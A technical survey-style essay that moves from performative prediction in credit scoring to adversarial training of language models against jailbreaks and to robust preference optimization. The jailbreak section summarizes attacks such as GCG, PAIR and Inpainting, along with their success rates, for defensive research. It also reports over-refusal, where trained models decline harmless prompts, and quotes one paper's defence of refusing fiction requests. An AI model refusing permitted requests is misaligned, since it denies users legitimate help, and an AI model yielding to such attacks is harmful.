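Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every applicant and moving a distance d costs d². Rejected applicants within a distance of 1 of the boundary move just across it, and the rest stay put. A bank that knows the benefit and the cost could compensate with a stricter boundary, but for general cost functions, even approximating the bank's best result is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a local optimum is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of local-search problems with no known efficient algorithm.

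A simpler version has a linear score and a quadratic cost. Let the score θᵀx rise with an applicant's predicted risk of default, and let θ_S be the weights on the features that applicants can change. If the benefit is −θᵀx′ and the cost is ‖x′_S − x_S‖²/(2ε), setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x'_S=x_S-\varepsilon\,\theta_S$$

ε measures how easily applicants change. They all shift by the same amount in the same direction. With weights of norm 2 and ε = 0.5, the shift is 1.0 and lowers each applicant's score by 2.0. With weights of norm 3 and the same ε, the shift is 1.5 and lowers each score by 4.5.

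Suppose the bank trains with a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 1.0 around its old records. The response to the model with norm 2 lies on the edge of this ball. If training instead produces weights of norm 3, the response falls outside the ball and the guarantee no longer holds. A radius of 1.5 would cover both responses but would be larger than necessary for the model with norm 2.

The ball also contains shifts that no applicant has a reason to cause. Applicants all want lower scores, but a Wasserstein adversary lowers the scores of people who will default and raises the scores of people who will repay, because both changes increase the loss. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) draws the same contrast between adapting to a shift with a particular structure and guarding against every shift in a ball.

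### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general framework for such responses. Each model θ induces its own distribution D(θ), and the distribution map takes θ to D(θ). The map covers gaming and self-fulfilling predictions, as when a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from strategic classification mainly in assuming that people respond smoothly instead of modeling what they want.

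The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data it induces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that it induces, so retraining on that data returns the same model:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

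Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is 1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. With squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = ε = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True probability when X = 1 | Performative risk |
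|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before any forecast affects the coin | 0.20 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast is nearly 7 points too high, but it has a lower loss because it makes the coin more predictable.

A developer can often reach a stable model by retraining repeatedly on the data that the last model induced. For the coin, each round sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2 times its previous value, which gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, and removes four-fifths of the remaining error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the error also shrinks by a constant factor per round (*linear convergence*) in a much more general setting. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upward at no less than some fixed rate. The map must also be *ε-sensitive*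 for a small enough ε:

$$W_1\left(D(\theta),D(\theta')\right)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Applicants with the quadratic cost satisfy this with the same ε as in their response formula. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

The optimal model is harder to find because the developer has to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

### A ball around each predicted response

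If the developer guesses the distribution map wrong, the resulting model can predict worse than one that ignores its inputs. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a linear regression. In a one-feature version, the outcome equals the original feature plus noise, and people raise the feature to get a higher prediction. A developer who assumes that the feature rises by 1 per unit of the model's weight on it chooses a weight of 0.59 and expects a squared error of 0.29 beyond the noise. If people respond ten times as strongly, that error is 12.3, compared with 1.0 for a model that always predicts zero.

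Xue and Sun protect against wrong guesses with a KL ball around the predicted response to every θ:

$$\mathcal U=\left\{\tilde D:\ \mathrm{KL}\left(\tilde D(\theta)\,\|\,D(\theta)\right)\le\rho\ \text{ for every }\theta\right\}$$

The center of the ball now moves with the model. The radius therefore has to cover only the error in the predicted response, not the response itself. If the true map lies in this set, the robust risk is an upper bound on the true performative risk. Its dual form is the one for an ordinary KL ball, with D(θ) in place of the training data, so the trainer again minimizes over θ and a single price λ. Their algorithm alternates between the two:

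1. Hold λ fixed and find the θ that minimizes the expected value of exp(ℓ/λ) under D(θ). If people respond by a known formula, the trainer applies the formula to the original records and optimizes through it.
2. Hold θ fixed and find the best λ by a one-dimensional search.
3. Repeat until λ stops changing.

Ordinary KL training reweights a fixed dataset. Here, the first step also accounts for how the data would change with θ. This can make the problem nonconvex, so the algorithm may stop at a suboptimal model.

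In Xue and Sun's toy example, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θz, and z is normally distributed with mean f(θ) and standard deviation σ. The robust risk is then

$$\theta f(\theta)+\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}\,|\theta|$$

which is the performative risk plus a penalty on the size of θ. Take f(θ) = 1 + θ, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.02, so the penalty is 0.2|θ|. The non-robust choice is θ = −0.5 and the robust choice is −0.4. If the predicted response is right, their expected losses are −0.25 and −0.24, and in the worst case they are −0.15 and −0.16. Robustness costs 0.01 in one case and gains 0.01 in the other. Xue and Sun add that the worst-case advantage can grow without limit as the slope of f approaches zero. That can't happen while θ stays between −1 and 1, because for a small enough slope both methods choose −1.

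They also argue that if the true response to the robust model is within the radius, the model falls short of the true optimum by at most about √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss at that optimum. But the proof treats the average loss at the optimum as the same under the predicted and true responses, so the bound appears to need another term for the difference.

### Choosing the radius for a response model

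To choose the radius ρ, Xue and Sun list the distribution maps they consider plausible. They then search for the smallest radius at which the robust model's predicted response is within ρ of its response under every map on the list. They have to search because changing the radius changes the model and therefore the response.

For quadratic costs, they estimate the divergence as if the features were normally distributed. Suppose the features that applicants can change are uncorrelated with variance 1, the weights on them have norm 2, and the true ε is 1.0 instead of the assumed 0.5. The predicted and true responses are 1.0 apart, and the divergence is 0.5. If robust training shrinks the weights to norm 1, the divergence falls to 0.125. Because a larger radius shrinks the weights, it also reduces the divergence it has to cover, and bisection finds the radius that equals the divergence.

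The population in Xue and Sun's experiment was a finite set of 14,878 records. Shifting these records by two different amounts generally produces two sets with no record in common, so the actual KL divergence is infinite, even though the normal approximation gives a finite value. Strictly speaking, the guarantee then doesn't apply to the data in the experiment. The Wasserstein distance would be finite (1.0 for the weights of norm 2), and Xue and Sun suggest a Wasserstein version as future work.

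### Credit scoring with the wrong response strength

The records came from *Give Me Some Credit*, a Kaggle competition dataset, and the task was to predict who would default on a debt. Applicants could change three of the nine features. Xue and Sun trained logistic regressions assuming ε was 0.5, then tested them with true values of ε between 0 and 1. They ran 30 trials according to the main text, but 10 according to the appendix.

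As the radius grew, the loss became more even across the possible values of ε. The robust model could improve more on the worst case when the range of true values was wide. The calibrated radii did not produce overly cautious models. The non-robust model did better at large radii.

In a second experiment, Xue and Sun correctly modeled how two features would respond but wrongly assumed that the other seven would not. The robust model did better in the worst case when the error was moderate or large. When there was no error, the non-robust model did better because it already minimizes the right objective.

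In the first experiment, the robust model with a radius of 0.04 had a lower balanced error rate (the average of the error rates for the two classes) at every true ε from 0 to 1, including 0.5, where the assumed response was correct. Xue and Sun point out that training minimized the cross-entropy loss, not the error rate. Some of the improvement in error rate may therefore have little to do with robustness to a wrong response model.

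### Robust retraining

A developer with no response model can retrain on new data and use a robust loss each time. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, did this with f-divergence balls. They proved linear convergence to a robustly stable model if

$$\omega\,\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here γ is the strong convexity of the robust objective and β is its smoothness. The theorem assumes that some factor ω limits how far the worst-case distribution can move when the data move by one unit.

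On the credit data, ordinary and robust retraining both converged at ε = 0.01, and robust retraining also converged at ε = 1. At ε = 10, both stayed within a small neighborhood, and at ε = 100 neither converged. Peet-Pare and colleagues then made synthetic data in which a linear classifier had to trade off accuracy on an 80% majority against accuracy on a 20% minority. At ε = 0.5, robust retraining raised minority accuracy from 54.0% to 66.0% without using group labels. But it lowered majority accuracy by more, from 89.8% to 73.8%, and overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.5%.

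Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, use Wasserstein balls instead. As in Sinha and colleagues' method, they put a price on distance and accept whatever radius results. Their price λ(θ) may depend on the model, so the ball can change size during retraining. Each round has three steps:

1. Deploy the current model and collect data on how people respond.
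2. Move each new example to the point that maximizes the loss minus λ(θ) times the squared distance.
3. Hold the moved examples fixed and choose the θ that minimizes their average penalized loss.

A second version takes one gradient step instead of the full minimization. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) had earlier combined Wasserstein balls with retraining, but according to Wang and colleagues, its method required an exact minimization in every round.

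The convergence proof requires an ε-sensitive map, a smooth loss, and a λ(θ) that changes smoothly. The penalized loss must also be strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in the moved example. If the second step is inexact, the models converge only to a neighborhood of the stable model.

How much room these conditions leave for people to respond depends on the price. Suppose the model is a single number θ with loss (z − θ)²/2, and changing θ by one unit shifts the average outcome by ε. Ordinary retraining converges for ε below 1. For a constant price λ, Wang and colleagues' condition works out to

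$$\varepsilon<1-\frac1\lambda$$

The limit is 0.98 at λ = 50, 0.8 at λ = 5 and 0.5 at λ = 2. At λ = 1 the guarantee is lost even if nobody responds. More robustness means a lower λ, which leaves less room for a response. If outcomes move in the opposite direction to θ, as when applicants game a score, retraining does stop converging at this limit. If they move in the same direction, retraining converges for any ε below 1, as long as λ is above 1.

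Wang and colleagues also bound the difference in robust risk between the stable model and the optimal one. The bound is proportional to ε², so it falls to a quarter if people respond half as strongly.

### The Wasserstein credit simulation

Wang and colleagues used the same credit data, again with three changeable features and the response x_S − εθ_S. Full retraining converged within 20 rounds for ε up to 100. The gradient version was slower, and at ε = 100 its parameters began to oscillate.

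They then compared classification accuracy after people had responded. ERM was best at ε = 0, but at the positive values they tested, up to 80, both the Wasserstein method and a KL method did better than ERM. They attribute the KL method to Xue and Sun but describe it as a search for a stable model. Xue and Sun look for an optimal one, so the comparison may be weak evidence about their algorithm.

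Accuracy with the Wasserstein method even rose as ε increased. Wang and colleagues think the robust classifier pushed people into positions where a straight boundary separates the classes better. This is hard to reconcile with their response formula, which moves everyone by the same vector and so leaves the classes as separable as before. It seems more likely that the boundary's position relative to the data changed.

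The paper's convergence tests used the penalty λ(θ) = 30 + 0.1‖θ‖². The penalty rises with the size of the weights, so the ball shrinks for the models that provoke the largest responses. The data already include the response to the current model, so the ball doesn't have to cover that shift. But a developer who worries about stronger reactions to steeper models would want the ball to grow with the weights.

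### How realistic the assumptions are

Strong convexity is a strict condition even for simple models. In logistic regression, the loss on a single example is strongly convex only because of the penalty on the squared weights. With the penalty that Xue and Sun used, the condition for ordinary retraining could hold only for ε below 0.002, far less than the 0.5 they assumed. Their own method doesn't use retraining, so it doesn't depend on this condition. Peet-Pare and colleagues' results at ε = 1 and 10 suggest that retraining often works at values of ε far above those for which it is proven to work.

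A neural network's loss usually isn't convex in its parameters, and very different parameters can give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Predictions are also closer to what people can observe. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that institutions mostly keep their models private, and applicants see only the decisions. Chen and colleagues add that even someone who knew the whole model might be able to compare only a few options.

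A distribution map also has to produce the same distribution each time the same model is deployed, however people behaved in between. But borrowers may take years to adjust, and attackers who probe a finished model can keep finding new weaknesses in it. Some researchers model slow adjustment with a *transition map*, in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model. For example, if half of the people who haven't yet responded do so in each round, an eighth of the population still hasn't responded after three rounds.

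None of the credit experiments used real strategic responses. Perdomo and colleagues, Peet-Pare and colleagues, Xue and Sun, and Wang and colleagues all started from real records and computed the applicants' reactions. Xue and Sun varied the strength of the response, but the true response still had the form they assumed. Agreement among these experiments is therefore weak evidence about how real borrowers would behave.

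Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Each deployment reveals the response to only one model, and trying out many models on loan applicants would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical. Data are easier to get when predictions change outcomes but not features, as when a school gives extra help to students to whom a model assigns a low chance of graduating. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a few such studies with real data, but the data are not public.

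Bracale and colleagues propose comparing data from before and after one or more deployments to estimate the cost function that best explains the change. A better estimate would reduce the error that a robust method has to cover. However, a finite number of deployments can't identify an arbitrary cost function, so they restrict it to a family called Bregman divergences, which includes quadratic costs. If the true cost lies outside that family, the predicted response to a very different model may still be wrong.

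## Adversarial training of language models

Researchers can use a simple formula to model how borrowers respond to credit scores, but they have no such formula for how attackers write prompts. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword the requests until a model answers. A reworded prompt that succeeds is called a *jailbreak*. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

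The obvious defense is to generate jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them, but searching for jailbreaks in text is slow. GCG, a common attack, evaluates the model about 2,570 times for a single prompt.

### Perturbing the embedding

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Text changes only by whole tokens, but an embedding can change by any amount, so gradient ascent works on it as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built *continuous adversarial training* (CAT) on this. Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that." The trainer repeats three steps:

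1. Add a perturbation δ to the prompt's embedding and take ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, keeping each token's change within a limit.
2. With the perturbation in place, change the model so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model stays useful.

Writing x + δ for the perturbed embedding and u for the ordinary conversations, the objective is

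$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right]$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the harmful answer and 0.1 to the refusal on the perturbed prompt, the first bracket is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.5, the bracket falls to −3.91. The bracket has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues use cutoffs to stop training from pushing either term too far.

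This is almost pointwise adversarial training, and therefore almost DRO over an infinity-Wasserstein ball of embeddings. The difference is that the adversary raises the probability of one particular harmful answer instead of maximizing the whole training loss.

An earlier method, R2D2, trained on GCG's text attacks and needed more than 2,500 passes through the model to generate each attack. CAT needs 20, and Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that it uses at least 299 times fewer passes over a whole training run.

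Most perturbed embeddings match no real text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against attacks written in text. The perturbations do seem to matter, because the same fine-tuning without them made a small model no more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value they report (0.0075) implies only four models. Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They prove an upper bound on a simplified transformer's error under input attacks, and the bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. However, the transformer learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, which is very different from a chat model deciding whether to refuse.

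### Giving the hardest prompts more weight

CAT averages its losses over the harmful prompts, so a few prompts on which the model still fails have little influence. WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps CAT's attack but replaces this average with the robust risk over a KL ball. It also adds a small penalty on the divergence to keep the weights from concentrating on too few prompts. The loss on ordinary conversations is still a plain average.

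Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to three methods: CAT; CAPO, a preference-based variant of CAT; and the method in *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), which perturbs the embeddings of reworded prompts as well as plain ones. The ASR in the table is an average over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The last three columns show the share of 40 simple harmless queries that each model answered. "Learned" and "solved" are the two ways Zhang and colleagues set λ, which controls how strongly the weights favor high losses.

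| Model and base method | ASR, base (%) | ASR, λ learned (%) | ASR, λ solved (%) | Harmless, base (%) | Harmless, λ learned (%) | Harmless, λ solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3 | 0 | – | 97.5 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
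| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

The clearest gain is on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where ASR fell by more than half and the model answered only one fewer harmless query. On Zephyr-7B, the same change reduced ASR from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the resulting model refused more than half of the harmless queries. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model refusing more queries of all kinds.

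The gains over CAT are harder to judge. The tests used 40 harmful behaviors, so one behavior changes the ASR of any single attack by 2.5 percentage points. On Mistral-7B, nearly all of the improvement came from GCG, which succeeded on 13 behaviors against CAT and 7 against WARDEN. Zhang and colleagues also tested two copies of CAT on Llama3-8B, the released one and one they retrained, which had average ASRs of 1.25% and 6.25%. That gap is larger than all but one of WARDEN's gains over CAT.

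For CAPO on Mistral-7B, average ASR was lowest at an intermediate radius near 0.1, the KL radius in the ten-request example. ASR rose again at larger radii, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that training then concentrated on a few prompts. For other models and methods, they chose radii from 0.05 to 0.8. They tuned the radius like any other setting, without estimating how far an attacker could shift the prompts.

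How λ was set also mattered. A fixed λ of 5 gave an ASR of 53.6% in the same setting, worse than CAPO without reweighting. Either reweighting at the wrong strength is harmful, or results vary a lot between training runs.

### Widening the training distribution

Reweighting the training prompts can't add new kinds of prompts. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026; not the 0–1 loss team) point out that adversarially trained models still fail on requests that are merely translated or put in the past tense. They attribute these failures to a training set that covers too few of the ways people might phrase a harmful request. Their method, *Distributional Adversarial Training* (DAT), therefore changes the nominal distribution.

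DAT starts from harmful answers and looks for prompts that could have led to them. It uses a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and answers jointly and so can fill in a prompt when the answer is given. An ordinary language model can't easily do this because it writes from left to right. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors, kept the 16 per behavior that worked best against the model they were training, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. They also replaced the usefulness term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

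Their theorem compares two risks. Let R_pop be the average loss, under the worst embedding perturbation, on harmful prompts as they naturally occur, and R_diff the same average on the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$\left|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\right|\le 2Mt$$

where t is the *total variation* distance between natural and generated prompts for the same answer, averaged over harmful answers. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a share t of the probability, and each part that moves changes the loss by at most 2M. With M = 5 and t = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.5.

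The bound resembles a DRO guarantee but does not take a worst case over distributions. A DRO trainer would let an adversary choose any distribution in a total-variation ball around the generated prompts. The adversary would move a share t of the probability to the prompts with the highest loss, so training would concentrate on those prompts. In DAT, the allowance 2Mt is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one the trainer picks. DAT's only adversary perturbs embeddings. The bound also concerns harmful prompts at their natural frequencies, but an attacker can send the same rare prompt every time.

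The experiments also depart from the theorem. Hu and colleagues did not measure t, and keeping the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution that the theorem describes. This selection resembles one round of CVaR reweighting at the 1.6% level. The training loss has no upper or lower bound, although clipping would supply one. Hu and colleagues also set no effective limit on the size of the perturbations, so only the number and size of the gradient steps restrained the adversary.

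They tested DAT on 100 harmful behaviors with GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, Inpainting and repeated direct requests. The "any attack" column counts a behavior as broken if at least one of the five attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of prompts the model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. "MixAT with GCG" is a version of MixAT that also trains on some GCG prompts.

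| Model and training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Best-of-N (%) | Inpainting (%) | Any attack (%) | XSTest answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no defense | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B, diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
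| Qwen2.5-14B, no defense | 92 | 45 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT's lead comes entirely from the Inpainting attack. Without it, the any-attack figure on Llama3-8B would be at most 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT. DAT closes a serious gap that the other methods left open, but its training prompts and Inpainting's attack prompts both come from diffusion models.

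In the ablations, the quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. On Llama3-8B, training on 16 generated prompts per behavior instead of 1 cut Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead, Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt.

### Weights, coverage and neighborhoods

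Suppose a training set has 100 harmful requests, and the model fails on two of them. It also fails on any request in the past tense, but the training set has none. WARDEN gives the two failures more weight but can't address the past-tense failures. DAT adds past-tense requests only if the diffusion model generates some. Embedding perturbations protect a neighborhood around each request, but nobody knows in advance whether that neighborhood includes the request's past-tense version.

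In the table, perturbations alone (CAT) stopped Best-of-N but not Inpainting, while varied prompts alone stopped Inpainting but not Best-of-N. WARDEN's weights affect only how the trainer combines the losses, so they would be easy to apply to DAT's prompts, but neither team tried this.

Varying the perturbations also helps. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) perturb a model's internal state in up to 512 directions, chosen to change its behavior strongly and in different ways. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both did better than a single direction aimed at one fixed answer. In their tests, DAT only slightly reduced the harm from CodeChameleon, a code-based attack. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, the attack scored 23.3 against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 19.4 after DAT and 6.3 after their own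 method. *CHASE* (2026) also reports a benefit from variety, finding that training on attacks discovered by reinforcement learning gives broader robustness than training on fixed templates.

A different weakness of CAT and DAT is that they train toward one fixed refusal, which teaches a model how to begin a reply but not how to switch to refusing partway through a harmful one. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) instead trains on the model's own answers. A frozen copy of the model receives the plain request, which it refuses, while the copy being trained receives the attacked version and writes an answer. If a judge rates that answer harmful, training moves the trained copy's predictions toward the frozen copy's at each token. The training loss uses a KL divergence to compare the two copies' predictions, not to define an ambiguity set.

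### How much depends on the tester

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked the released DAT models, using the same 100 behaviors as Hu and colleagues. At least one attack succeeded on 44% of the behaviors for Qwen2.5-14B and 47% for Llama3-8B, compared with the 18% and 36% that Hu and colleagues reported. Most of the increase came from PAIR, whose success rate rose from 0% to 35% on one model and from 8% to 38% on the other. They caution that such comparisons depend on PAIR's implementation and budget.

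Their own method brought the any-attack figures down to 14% and 8%. But they trained it on prompts from GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and Inpainting, then tested it with the same attacks on new behaviors, whereas DAT was not trained on PAIR.

The results for MixAT changed even more. Dékány and colleagues measured an any-attack ASR of 5% for Qwen2.5-14B trained by MixAT with GCG prompts, using seven kinds of attack on 40 behaviors. Hu and colleagues measured 75% for the released model when they included Inpainting among the attacks. WARDEN's average ASRs may also be too low, because they leave out PAIR. Zhang and colleagues report an average ASR of 6.25% for Llama3-8B trained with CAT, but in Dékány and colleagues' tests of the same combination, PAIR alone succeeded on 70% of behaviors.

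Few tests have gone beyond 14 billion parameters. The largest model here is Qwen2.5-32B, on which MixAT lowered the any-attack ASR from 100% to 7.5%, compared with 82.5% for CAT. Training took about five hours on two processors and cost roughly $53, so cost is not a major obstacle at this size. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try models of 70 billion parameters or more. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) suggests that size may matter less than expected. It covers seven models from 3 to 14 billion parameters and finds that size doesn't predict robustness, and that the models' ranking depends on how the tester judges success. The base models in the experiments above date from 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear how much these methods would add to the safety training of current models.

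### The cost in refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that a model trained with R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and it had learned to refuse commands. Standard multiple-choice exams don't reveal this problem because they usually don't use the model's chat format. The WARDEN variant that answered only 47.5% of harmless queries lost less than 2 points on MMLU, one such exam.

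XSTest is a harder test of the same thing, but its scores are comparable only within one paper. Three papers report different scores for the original Qwen2.5-14B, though all found large losses after robust training. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, the share of prompts the model answered fell from 99.2% to 40.4% with MixAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report a fall from 84.0% to 50.0% with DAT and to 31.2% with self-distillation, and Hu and colleagues report a fall from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT.

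The harmless prompts that these models refuse often resemble harmful ones in wording or framing. Among harmless prompts that use a word such as "kill" in an innocent sense, the original Qwen2.5-14B refused 8%, the DAT version 20% and the self-distilled version 68%. *CHASE* reports that its model over-refuses mainly fictional and role-playing requests, and defends this on the grounds that many jailbreaks use the same framing, but novelists with harmless requests would still object to being refused.

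The increase in refusals of harmless prompts also varies between models. Chen and colleagues found that DAT raised the refusal rate on borderline but harmless prompts from 10.0% to 27.4% for Llama3-8B, but only from 1.2% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B. Their own method gave a lower rate of 19.5% on Llama3-8B, perhaps partly because they had trained it on other prompts from the same benchmark.

Including ordinary conversations in the training greatly reduces refusals of harmless requests. After one round of self-distillation, Llama3-8B answered 75.6% of XSTest when trained with these conversations and none of it when trained without them. But ordinary conversations contain few harmless requests that sound harmful. The adversary searches for worst cases only among harmful requests, while the loss on harmless ones is averaged, so these rare requests have little effect on training.

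The perturbations may add to the problem. The usual robust objective for images assumes that a small change doesn't alter the correct label. But if the embedding of a harmful request is moved far enough, it may represent a harmless request, which the model is still trained to refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues found that larger perturbation limits made a model more robust and less useful, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

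## Robust objectives in preference learning and fine-tuning

Besides training a chat model to refuse harmful requests, developers shape much of its everyday behavior using people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The people who later use the model may judge differently.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The developer fits a *reward model* r that scores each answer, assuming that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))). An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should therefore win 88% of comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to maximize its reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this training.

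*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. In the best solution to the RLHF problem, an answer's reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Here π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the trained and reference models. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the margin and the loss are

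$$m_\theta=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),\qquad \ell=\log\left(1+e^{-m_\theta}\right)$$

Training starts at a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one gives a margin of 0.14 and a loss of 0.63.

After training, users may send different prompts (a covariate shift) or prefer different answers to the same prompts than the raters did (a Y|X shift). The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such changes to disagreement among raters, biased selection of raters or data, and drift over time. In RLHF, the reward model may also be less accurate on the new kinds of answers that the language model learns to write.

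### What an adversary can do to a comparison

Robust DPO replaces the average loss with the worst case over an ambiguity set of comparisons:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_Q\left[\log\left(1+e^{-m_\theta(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\right)\right]$$

An adversary limited to a KL ball around the training data can only change how often each recorded comparison occurs. Suppose the data consist of one pair of answers, and a tenth of the raters prefer the second. At a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise their share to about 26%. If no rater preferred the second answer, the share stays at zero. A Wasserstein adversary can alter the prompt or the answers, or reverse the preference, and the developer sets how much each change counts toward the radius.

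Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed both versions in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Their KL algorithm weights each comparison by exp(ℓ/τ) for a fixed τ. At τ = 0.01, one of the values they used, a comparison gets about 148 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower. Their Wasserstein algorithm adds a penalty on the root mean square steepness of the loss, as in the type-2 approximation for image classifiers. The theorem behind it assumes a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, so the theorem covers sampling error but not the change in users' preferences that motivates the method.

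In Xu and colleagues' proofs, robust training also needs more data than ordinary DPO. For a simple class of models trained on n examples, the trained parameters approach the ideal robust ones at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They leave open whether a better proof would give a faster rate.

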